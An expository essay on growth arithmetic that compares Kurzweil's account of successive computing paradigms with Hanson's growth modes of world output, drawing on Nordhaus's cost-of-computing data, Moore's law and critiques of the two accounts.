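# Successive computing technologies and the growth rate of the whole economy

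## Two things that can grow: a technology and an economy

Technological progress and economic growth are related but distinct. A technology improves when it does one job better or more cheaply, whereas an economy grows when it produces more in total. Both can grow exponentially, and writers on the long-run future often discuss them together. Two accounts have shaped much of that discussion. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil described computing as a chain of technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, in which each took over as its predecessor neared its limits and calculating power per dollar kept growing exponentially or faster. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a few long eras (hunting, farming, industry), each with its own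 growth rate of total world output.

The curves in the two accounts plot different quantities, and comparing them takes some arithmetic and a little economics. The accounts look similar because both have successive stages and exponential curves, and both authors used them to argue that far faster change could come within a century.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time, usually a year. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. It then always takes the same time to double, whatever its size, and this is called the doubling time. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives roughly the doubling time in years. The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693.

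The world economy is a slow example. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1 per cent for the year, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Dividing 70 by each rate gives a doubling time for world output of about 22.6 years at the 2026 pace and 20 years at the 2025 pace. Over a century, the lower rate multiplies output about 21 times and the higher one about 31 times.

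Kurzweil estimated that by 2001 computer speed per dollar was doubling every year, a growth rate of 100 per cent. The rule of thumb works well only for rates up to about 10 per cent a year, and here it would wrongly give a doubling time of 0.7 years. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate as a decimal, and for g = 1 it gives one year. Doubling every year for a decade multiplies speed per dollar by 1,024, while world output growing at 3.1 per cent a year gains about 36 per cent over the same period.

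Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, only when the doubling time gets shorter. A quantity that doubles every year for fifty years grows enormously, but its growth doesn't accelerate, because its doubling time stays at one year. One way for the doubling time to shorten is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If something grows at 5 per cent a year and that rate doubles every twenty years, its doubling time is about 14 years at the start, 7 years after twenty years, and 3.5 years after forty. Kurzweil claimed a pattern of this kind for computing. Hanson's eras instead have a roughly steady growth rate within each era and a large jump between one era and the next.

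### Paradigms and S-curves

A technological paradigm, in Kurzweil's sense, is "a method or approach to solving a problem", such as making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip. It improves until engineers have exhausted its potential. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil gave the vacuum tube as an illustration. Engineers made tubes smaller and smaller until they could shrink them no further and still keep the vacuum. The transistor then took over, and it worked on a different principle altogether. (Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, had already used the phrase in economics for something broader, the shared outlook that guides how firms pose and solve their technical problems.)

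Comparing a vacuum tube machine with a transistor machine requires a measure that applies to both. Kurzweil used price-performance, which is how much of a technical service a fixed sum of money buys. He measured calculation in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation.

Within one paradigm, performance tends to follow an S-curve: slow improvement at first, then fast, then slowing towards a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, lists the logistic curve as one of the two most common versions. Its formula is

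Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

where Y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. It follows that the growth rate at any moment equals b × (1 − Y/L). Take a ceiling of 1,000 and a b of 50 per cent a year. When performance stands at 10, it grows at 49.5 per cent a year. At 500 the rate is 25 per cent, and at 900 it is 5 per cent. So the percentage growth rate falls from the very beginning, although the yearly gain in absolute terms keeps rising until the halfway point. On an ordinary chart the first half of an S-curve looks like acceleration. On a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line, the same stretch already bends downwards.

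A chain of S-curves can still add up to roughly exponential growth. Suppose each new paradigm has a ceiling 32 times as high as the last one and arrives ten years later. Since 32 is 2⁵, the price-performance of the best machines doubles five times a decade, or once every two years on average. Growth is fairly smooth if each paradigm starts to overtake the previous one while that one is still improving, and more step-like if they overlap less. In both cases, the average doubling time is the interval between paradigms multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between successive ceilings.

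The pace of the whole chain therefore depends on how often a new paradigm arrives and how much higher its ceiling is. If neither changes, the doubling time stays the same, however many paradigms follow one another. It gets shorter only if the intervals shrink or the jumps grow. In the extreme case, each interval is half the one before, say ten years, then five, then two and a half. Infinitely many paradigms then fit into twenty years, and the curve goes to infinity at the end of them. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a model of this type, Coren's "logistic escalation", in which ever shorter and steeper S-curves lead up to a singularity. No physical quantity can reach infinity, so any real process of this kind would have to diverge from the model at some point.

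Improvements can also multiply. A better circuit design might make a computer twice as fast and a better way of scheduling its instructions three times as fast, making it six times as fast overall. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add (exactly for continuous growth, and approximately for small yearly rates). Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, worked out what happens when k identical S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply one another. Well before the first midpoint, all k curves are climbing, and the product grows k times as fast as any one curve alone. At each midpoint, one more curve begins to flatten and soon contributes almost nothing, so the product's growth rate falls in steps from k times a single curve's rate towards zero. With a fixed set of improvements, growth therefore slows, even if it looks exponential over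 a short period, so lasting exponential growth requires new S-curves to keep arriving.

In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil claimed that new technologies keep arriving and that technological progress therefore grows exponentially or faster. He gave two reasons. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, as when they use existing computers to lay out a new chip. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into improving it further. In his simplified model, the first feedback alone produces exponential growth, and the two together produce double-exponential growth.

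Researchers disagree about how well S-curves describe technological improvement over long periods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats long-run improvement in every field of technology as a noisy exponential, and S-curves as adequate only for short segments. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting in theory and practice, instead describes large S-curves that analysts can break down into a cascade of smaller ones. If that is right, a series of paradigms that looks like an endless exponential may be the lower half of one much larger S-curve, and nobody can tell which it is from the shape of the early record alone.

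### The whole economy and its parts

Hanson measures the economy by world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* put it at about $50 trillion a year at the time, and listed bananas, submarines and magazine articles among the things it includes. These things have no common physical unit, so economists use prices to add them up. They adjust for inflation so that a general rise in prices isn't counted as growth. If every price doubles but production stays the same, world product does not change.

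A sector's expenditure share is the fraction of all spending that goes to its products. If a household spends $4,000 a month, including $200 on computing in all forms, its expenditure share for computing is 5 per cent. Single sectors of a modern economy often have small shares. Hanson observed that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of activity in advanced countries.

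Shares move when prices move, and the direction depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is a measure of how readily buyers or producers replace one good or input with another when relative prices change. Train and coach tickets on the same route have a high elasticity, because many travellers will switch for a modest saving. Cars and tyres have a low one, since cheap tyres do not lead anyone to put eight of them on a car. Suppose the price of computing falls by half while the household's other prices and its total budget stay the same:

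- With an elasticity of 1, the household buys twice as much computing relative to everything else. The lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, and the share stays at 5 per cent.
- With an elasticity of 2, it buys four times as much in relative terms, and the share rises to about 9.5 per cent.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys only about 1.4 times as much, and the share falls to about 3.6 per cent.

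When a good gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Producers face the same kind of choice between inputs, such as a worker and a machine that can do part of the worker's job.

The example also shows the difference between price-performance and output. Price-performance is a ratio, so it can rise tenfold in a year when nobody buys a computer. The amount of computing people buy equals their spending multiplied by price-performance, so if spending holds steady, the amount grows as fast as price-performance does. Twice as much computing is not necessarily worth twice as much to its user, however. Hanson pointed out that the power of a personal computer for its price had doubled every couple of years, but word processor users noticed only a small improvement from one generation to the next.

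To find out where growth in output comes from, economists also measure total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The American Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing real output by combined inputs. A bakery that bakes more bread by buying a second oven has added capital, while one that bakes more by rearranging its kitchen, with the same ovens and staff, has raised its total factor productivity.

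Growth accounting applies this distinction to whole economies, dividing measured output growth among labour, kinds of capital and total factor productivity. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 per cent, hours worked by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent, and that labour receives two thirds of all income and capital one third. Weighted by those shares, labour contributes about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and capital about 1.3. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. This is what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the "unexplained portion" of growth, so it includes measurement errors as well as the effect of better methods.

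Computers can enter these accounts in two places. If a chipmaker gets more computing out of the same workers and equipment, its total factor productivity rises. If a bakery then buys the cheaper computers, they count as part of its capital.

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most sectors and that prompts further inventions in them. The usual examples are steam, electricity and computing. Such technologies spread slowly. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) dates electricity's adoption to the 1880s–1920s and computing's to the 1960s–2000s.

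### A paradigm and a growth mode compared

Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean a long period in which world product grows at a roughly steady rate, ended by a shift to a much faster rate. He estimated doubling times of about a quarter of a million years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Dividing history into modes is an interpretation, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* allows that growth could instead have accelerated continuously.

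| | Technological paradigm (Kurzweil) | Growth mode (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Price-performance of one service, computing | World product, the sum of everything produced |
| Unit | Calculations per second per $1,000, after inflation | Value of a year's output, after inflation; Hanson expressed it as the number of people it could support at subsistence |
| What starts a new stage | A new method takes over as the old one nears its limit | A rare change sets the whole economy growing much faster |
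| Must a new stage change the growth rate? | No; it may only keep the existing rate going | Yes, by definition |

Readers most easily confuse the two in the last row. Kurzweil wrote that a paradigm shift "enables exponential growth to continue". He also claimed that the rate of growth in computing has risen over time, but that is a separate claim about the data, and a new paradigm would still be one if the rate had stayed constant. For Hanson, even an impressive invention does not begin a new mode unless it changes the growth rate of world product.

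Kurzweil applied his law to all technology, and he expected the singularity to come from many technological revolutions acting on one another. But the series he measured over a century tracks only the cost of computing. Hanson's series covers everything people produce, including computing.

Computing power per dollar can double every year or two for a long time while world product doubles every twenty years. Hanson expected the total economy to contain processes that grow much faster than it does. He wrote that almost all of them slow down as they come up against the size of the economy, but very rarely one transforms it so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match. The question is when rapid growth in computing raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

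## Computing from relays to integrated circuits

Kurzweil drew his evidence about computing from 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. Their price-performance curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year when he wrote in 2001.

The machines belong to five paradigms. The earliest were electromechanical, such as the tabulators that counted punched cards for the United States census of 1890. Relay machines followed, built from switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes switched using a stream of electrons instead of moving parts, and transistors did so inside a small piece of solid material. The integrated circuit, or chip, put many transistors on one piece of silicon.

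Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil calculated that computing power doubles every year, because smaller transistors also make circuits faster. They sit closer together, so signals travel shorter distances. In two years, a chip has twice as many transistors and runs twice as fast, which gives it four times the computing power. Kurzweil expected this paradigm to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and he named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth.

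### How one paradigm replaces another

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, attributed the shift from one computing technology to the next to investment. As a paradigm matures and its gains shrink, companies and governments fund research into alternatives. By then the successor usually has a small market. When vacuum tubes reached their limit around 1960, manufacturers were already selling portable radios with transistors, so computer makers could switch to a working product.

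The dates of actual machines fit this only in part. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles a much larger sample of 253 devices. Its vacuum tube computers date from 1942 to 1961, its transistor computers from 1956 to 1979, and its microprocessor machines from 1971 onwards, so each technology overlapped with the next for five to eight years. The relay machines in the sample cover only 1939 to 1944. Tubes overtook relays because they switched far faster, and relays had hardly had time to reach a ceiling in computing by then.

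Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve in 2005 on 14 technologies from four markets. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never, whereas the usual expectation was that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up better. Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). The model predicted performance better than the standard growth curves. They also found that Moore's law did not generalize across markets.

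Kurzweil's long-run claim could still hold, because progress in steps can have the same average slope as a chain of S-curves. His account of how one technology replaces another is more open to doubt. If a technology can jump ahead again after a plateau, the plateau is poor evidence that the technology is finished, and investors can't rely on it to decide when to move on.

### The model behind the law

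Kurzweil's simplified model of the two feedbacks in his law has three variables. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computation. He made three assumptions:

V = C₁·W

dW/dt = C₂·N·V

N = N₀·e^(gt)

The model assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge, that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computing being done (spending times computing power per unit of cost), and that spending grows exponentially at a rate g. The second assumption represents the use of computers to design computers. Kurzweil told Edge that designers by then set a few high-level parameters and left twelve intermediate levels of the design to the computer.

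Kurzweil wrote the second assumption as an integral starting from time zero. Some knowledge has to exist at the start, because otherwise W and V would both stay at zero forever. With that added, the model is easy to solve. Put C₁·W in place of V, write k for C₁·C₂·N₀, and the result is

dV/dt = k·e^(gt)·V

so the growth rate of V at any moment is k·e^(gt). Integrating gives

V = V₀·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

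This is a double exponential. The growth rate rises in proportion to spending, so the doubling time falls by the same factor. If spending stays constant, g is zero and the solution reduces to V = V₀·e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

The solution that Kurzweil printed is different:

V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). This curve grows faster than an exponential, but its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage. If two such curves both grow at 10 per cent a year in year 20 and 20 per cent in year 40, the printed formula gives 30 per cent in year 60 and 40 per cent in year 80, while the correct solution gives 40 per cent and 80 per cent.

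The slip does no harm to his main claim, since the assumptions do lead to a double exponential. The formula that he fitted to the historical machines also has the right form:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In the formula, $1,000 buys roughly one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Differentiating the right-hand side shows that the logarithm rises by about 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) a year. Each doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, and dividing 0.301 by the annual rise gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. These are close to the round figures in his text, though in the formula the doubling time shrinks continuously instead of in three stages.

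Comparing the fitted formula with the model exposes a weakness in the spending assumption. The two match only if g equals ln 3.4 divided by 100, or about 1.2 per cent a year, which means that spending on computation doubles every 57 years. Actual spending grew much faster. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers built 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, an increase of more than a hundredfold in twenty years. These figures count units, not dollars, but no plausible change in price would bring the growth rate near 1.2 per cent a year. If progress had risen in proportion to spending, it would have accelerated much more than it did.

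The model is also sensitive to its first assumption, V = C₁·W, which Kurzweil called conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. Suppose instead that V is proportional to W raised to some power p, with spending held constant. Growth is exponential if p is 1, but knowledge and computing power reach infinity at a finite date if p is 2, and computing power grows only linearly if p is one half. The exponential growth therefore depends on the assumption that each addition to knowledge increases computing power by the same amount, which has to be tested against data.

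### Independent measurements

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured how fast machines carried out standard tasks and what the work cost. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. For early machines he relied mostly on addition times, and for modern ones on test suites that include chess and fluid dynamics. Linking different tests could have introduced errors that grew over time. As a check, a colleague had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion in the linked index.

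Nordhaus found that progress in computing sped up sharply around 1944. Before the Second World War the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. In a test that the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk worked six times as fast with an adding machine as by hand. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds on the addition problems against 120. Nordhaus estimated early progress at around 3 per cent a year, which he thought was probably close to the average for the whole economy at the time. The cost of computing then fell by 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 per cent a year after 1980.

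These are continuous rates, so 69.3 per cent a year means one doubling a year. The table converts his estimates for shorter periods into doubling times and compares them with Kurzweil's formula, evaluated at the middle of each period.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing, Nordhaus | Doubling time implied | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
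| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two estimates agree well for the end of the century but poorly for the beginning. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would multiply price-performance by about 10,000. Nordhaus's fitted trend shows a roughly twelvefold gain over those forty years, nearly all of it after 1945. However, he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. His post-war figures rest on much better records, and they show progress slowing for three decades before it sped up. He could not explain the slowdown.

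Nordhaus also noted that none of the standard tests of computer performance weights its tasks by their economic importance. Official American price indexes for computers fell much more slowly than his own, by about 18 to 31 per cent a year, partly because buyers pay for more than calculation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drive, the ports, the software and the box, few of which were getting cheaper as fast as the processor.

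In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled long data series on storing, transmitting and calculating with information. They measured each task in two ways, one of them per dollar, and judged all six trends to be roughly exponential at a constant rate. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the same data, keeping only the points that set a new record. They rejected a constant doubling time in all six series and found that progress had sped up.

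Nagy and colleagues could not determine from the data what kind of acceleration it was. They tried Kurzweil's double exponential, two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. After they penalised curves with more adjustable parameters, the double exponential ranked third, though the differences were very small. The joined exponentials did slightly better, which is at least compatible with a single jump like the one Nordhaus dated to the 1940s, but Nagy and colleagues declined to interpret their own breakpoints as technological revolutions. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasting, because a double exponential implies ever shorter doubling times, whereas the doubling time stays constant after a single jump.

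Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, made a different criticism in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). He argued that people had used the phrase for several different trends, and that the industry's record did not support the popular claim that chip performance doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that Moore's mature forecast was a doubling every two years, and that the proper test was overall price-performance, in which gains in density, speed and design multiply one another. Nordhaus attributed the 18-month figure to Moore himself, but Nagy and colleagues, like Kurzweil, give two years. On price-performance, Nordhaus's figures support Kurzweil, since computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than even an 18-month doubling would imply. But the same figures also support Tuomi's complaint about regularity, because doubling times ranged from 0.9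 to 3.2 years across the post-war decades.

All of these records end before 2010. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the cost series to newer types of chip and to cloud computing, in which users rent time on distant machines. They found that costs kept falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. Under Kurzweil's formula, the decline would have sped up in those years.

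### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's best-known forecast was that $1,000 would buy as much computing capacity as a human brain around 2023. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. His formula does reach that figure late in 2023.

Actual computing performance per dollar fell well short of Kurzweil's forecast. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* put the cost of a gigaflop, a billion arithmetic operations per second, at $0.03 in late 2017. At that price $1,000 buys about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, while Kurzweil's formula predicted 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the leading consumer graphics card in 2023, had a list price of $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion standard-precision operations per second. That is 5.2 × 10¹³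 per $1,000, or about one four-hundredth of the forecast. Its successor, the RTX 5090, released in January 2025, was faster but cost more ($1,999), so performance per $1,000 hardly changed.

A comparison using less precise arithmetic may be fairer. Kurzweil assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and AI programs do run on numbers rounded to a few digits. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 3,350 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, the least precise format it supports, a figure that favourably assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros. This gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per $1,000, about a twelfth of the target, more than a year after the target date. By the formula, the card was between four and a half and nine years late, depending on the arithmetic used, and neither figure includes the rest of the computer.

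Kurzweil's predictions for the largest machines were closer. He wrote that IBM's Blue Gene would deliver 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, but Nordhaus recorded it at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in November 2006. Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. The TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines first listed one above that speed in June 2013. But supercomputers can get faster because their owners spend more, so they're a weaker test of price-performance.

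One cause of the shortfall is that Kurzweil's one-year doubling time, unlike Moore's two-year one, required circuits to double in speed as well as in density. Clock speeds stopped rising at that pace in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. The Pentium 4 in Nordhaus's example ran at 3 billion cycles per second in 2005, and the fastest desktop processors twenty years later run at about 6 billion. Manufacturers made up for this by putting several processors on one chip, which may be why Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in the fall of costs a decade later than the end of rapid gains in speed. The sixth paradigm has not taken over either. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers and bond chips on top of one another, but the processors are still silicon integrated circuits.

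Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered, since even a large one would move the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on the doubling time. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if price-performance doubles every year, and by ten years if it doubles every three. He also wrote that hardware of this capacity was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence in machines, so little can be concluded about AI from the missed date alone.

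### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law describes the growth in transistor density but not the research spending behind it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured that spending in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, which rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, transistor density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years.

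Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level. That is a fall of nearly 7 per cent a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years. Moore's law held steady because the industry increased its effort quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

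In Kurzweil's second feedback, resources multiply the growth rate, so an 18-fold rise in them would have made progress 18 times as fast. But even his own fitted formula has the growth rate of price-performance rising by only about 70 per cent between 1971 and 2014, so the extra resources mostly maintained the existing pace.

Kurzweil could answer that growing resources were part of his law from the start and that the growth continued, as it did for four decades. But research effort that rises by 7 per cent a year in a world economy growing at about 3 per cent takes a share of total output that doubles roughly every eighteen years. Nagy and colleagues also cite an estimate by Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, that the cost of a chip plant doubled every three years. An industry that starts small can increase its spending this quickly for a long time, but not indefinitely unless the wider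 economy also begins to grow faster.

### Paradigm shifts in all technology

Kurzweil claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts across all technology doubles about every ten years. To illustrate this, he said that stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to spread, the printing press took about a century, and mobile phones and the web took a few years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

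Kurzweil's arithmetic roughly holds. If the rate of progress is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every decade, the twenty-first century's total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the 2000 rate. His figure is higher because he also expected the doubling to speed up. The same calculation gives 14 years of progress for the twentieth century, compared with his 20 or 25.

The items in the sum are much less clearly defined. Paradigm shifts, unlike calculations per second, have no physical unit, so someone has to decide that the printing press and the mobile phone each count as one. Kurzweil's measured examples outside computing, such as DNA sequencing, data transmission and the number of computers on the internet, also come mostly from information technology. Koh and Magee (2008) found slower progress in energy technologies than in information technologies. They attributed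 the difference to physical losses and efficiency limits, and to engineers' ability to improve the parts of an information system independently. Batteries are a familiar example of this slower progress. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from MIRI, an American research institute concerned with advanced AI, quotes the book *The Second Machine Age*, which describes technical progress in general as exponential but makes an exception for batteries because they are chemical rather than digital devices.

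The main evidence for the wider claim is a chart of milestones in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He took fifteen lists of major events, from the origin of life to recent inventions, and plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. He presented the agreement between lists by different compilers as a sign that the acceleration was real.

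Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of those lists for his own work, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that the lists weren't independent and that they depended on their compilers' judgement of which events were important. Modis also found that an S-curve fitted the milestones. On that reading, the pace of change was already near its peak by the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

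The choice of events alone can produce the pattern. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a list might include one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which lie on a straight line in a chart like Kurzweil's whatever the true pace of change. Someone who compiled a list the same way in 1900 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1900.

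According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole in 1904, based on the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

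## Hunting, farming and industry as growth modes

Hanson asked how few growth rates it takes to describe the whole history of world product, which avoids having to judge which events count as milestones. Most of the figures below come from the May 2000 revision of his paper. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that, in round numbers, each growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before it.

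### Fifty-four estimates over two million years

Hanson's series has 54 points, from 2 million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population estimates. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so extra output mostly fed extra people, and population is a rough guide to the size of the economy.

De Long estimated income per person from population growth, a method that Roodman (2020) retraced in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied that relation to all earlier periods. Roodman objected that the relation comes from an era when incomes were rising above subsistence, and may not hold for earlier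 periods. De Long's method has income per person rising by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Angus Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall. De Long also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for improvements in the quality and variety of products that ordinary statistics miss. Hanson used this adjusted series, in which annual growth over those two centuries is about 0.7 percentage points higher.

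For prehistory, Hanson replaced De Long's population estimates with two newer ones, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found problems with both. Geneticists inferred the first from the size of the breeding population that people today descend from, which may have been much smaller than the total population at the time. The source of the second multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. The product is about 9.7 million people, roughly twenty times the half million it states.

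These problems affect the estimated growth rate of the hunting mode less than one might expect. Growing from 10,000 people to the roughly 4 million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The older figures that Hanson discarded rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, a doubling every 206,000 years. But with so few data points, nobody can tell whether the population grew steadily in between or rose and crashed many times.

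### Two ways of combining exponentials

Hanson's simpler model adds up several exponential terms, each with its own doubling time. A fast-growing term that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time and then overtakes the rest. He needed four terms because the fit with three looked much worse.

His other model combines the terms with a constant-elasticity formula. For an old term x and a new term y, world product is

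C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The exponent a sets how abruptly output changes from one term to the other. If a equals 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, total output equals the larger of the two terms, so the switch is instant. As a approaches zero, the switch takes longer and longer. Hanson needed only three terms with this formula.

| Fit | Term | Doubling time | Largest term from | Times as fast as the previous term | Doublings of world product |
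|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | over 6.3 |
| Constant elasticity | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.9 |
| Constant elasticity | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 |
| Constant elasticity | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | over 9.2 |

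The two fits agree on hunting and farming but differ on industry, where one has a doubling time of 15 years and the other 6.3. The reason lies in how each model handles a slow transition. In both, the growth rate of world product is a weighted average of the growth rates of the old and new terms:

g = (1 − w)·g_old + w·g_new, where w = yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

When the new term grows much faster than the old one, w takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new term to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In a plain sum (a = 1), that is about 6.3 doublings, or 95 years for a term that doubles every 15 years. World growth took longer than that to speed up, so the sum needs an extra term, with a 58-year doubling time, to fit the slower transition. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for this term and thought it served only to slow the transition.

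The constant-elasticity formula can make the transition slower. Hanson estimates a at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which means w takes about 430 years to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, from roughly 1806 to 2234. On this fit, the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century was still falling towards 6.3 years, and the industrial transition was only half complete in 2020, whereas the sum has it finishing long ago. The historical data give little reason to choose one model over the other. Both have eight adjustable parameters, and Hanson reported average errors of 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the constant-elasticity fit, which he preferred.

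Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with his data. World product in his series rose 37-fold over the century. The sum model predicted a 35-fold rise. The constant-elasticity model predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in 2060. Its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, barely changed from the fit to the full data. Hanson concluded that the timing of a transition is harder to estimate than the growth rate that follows it.

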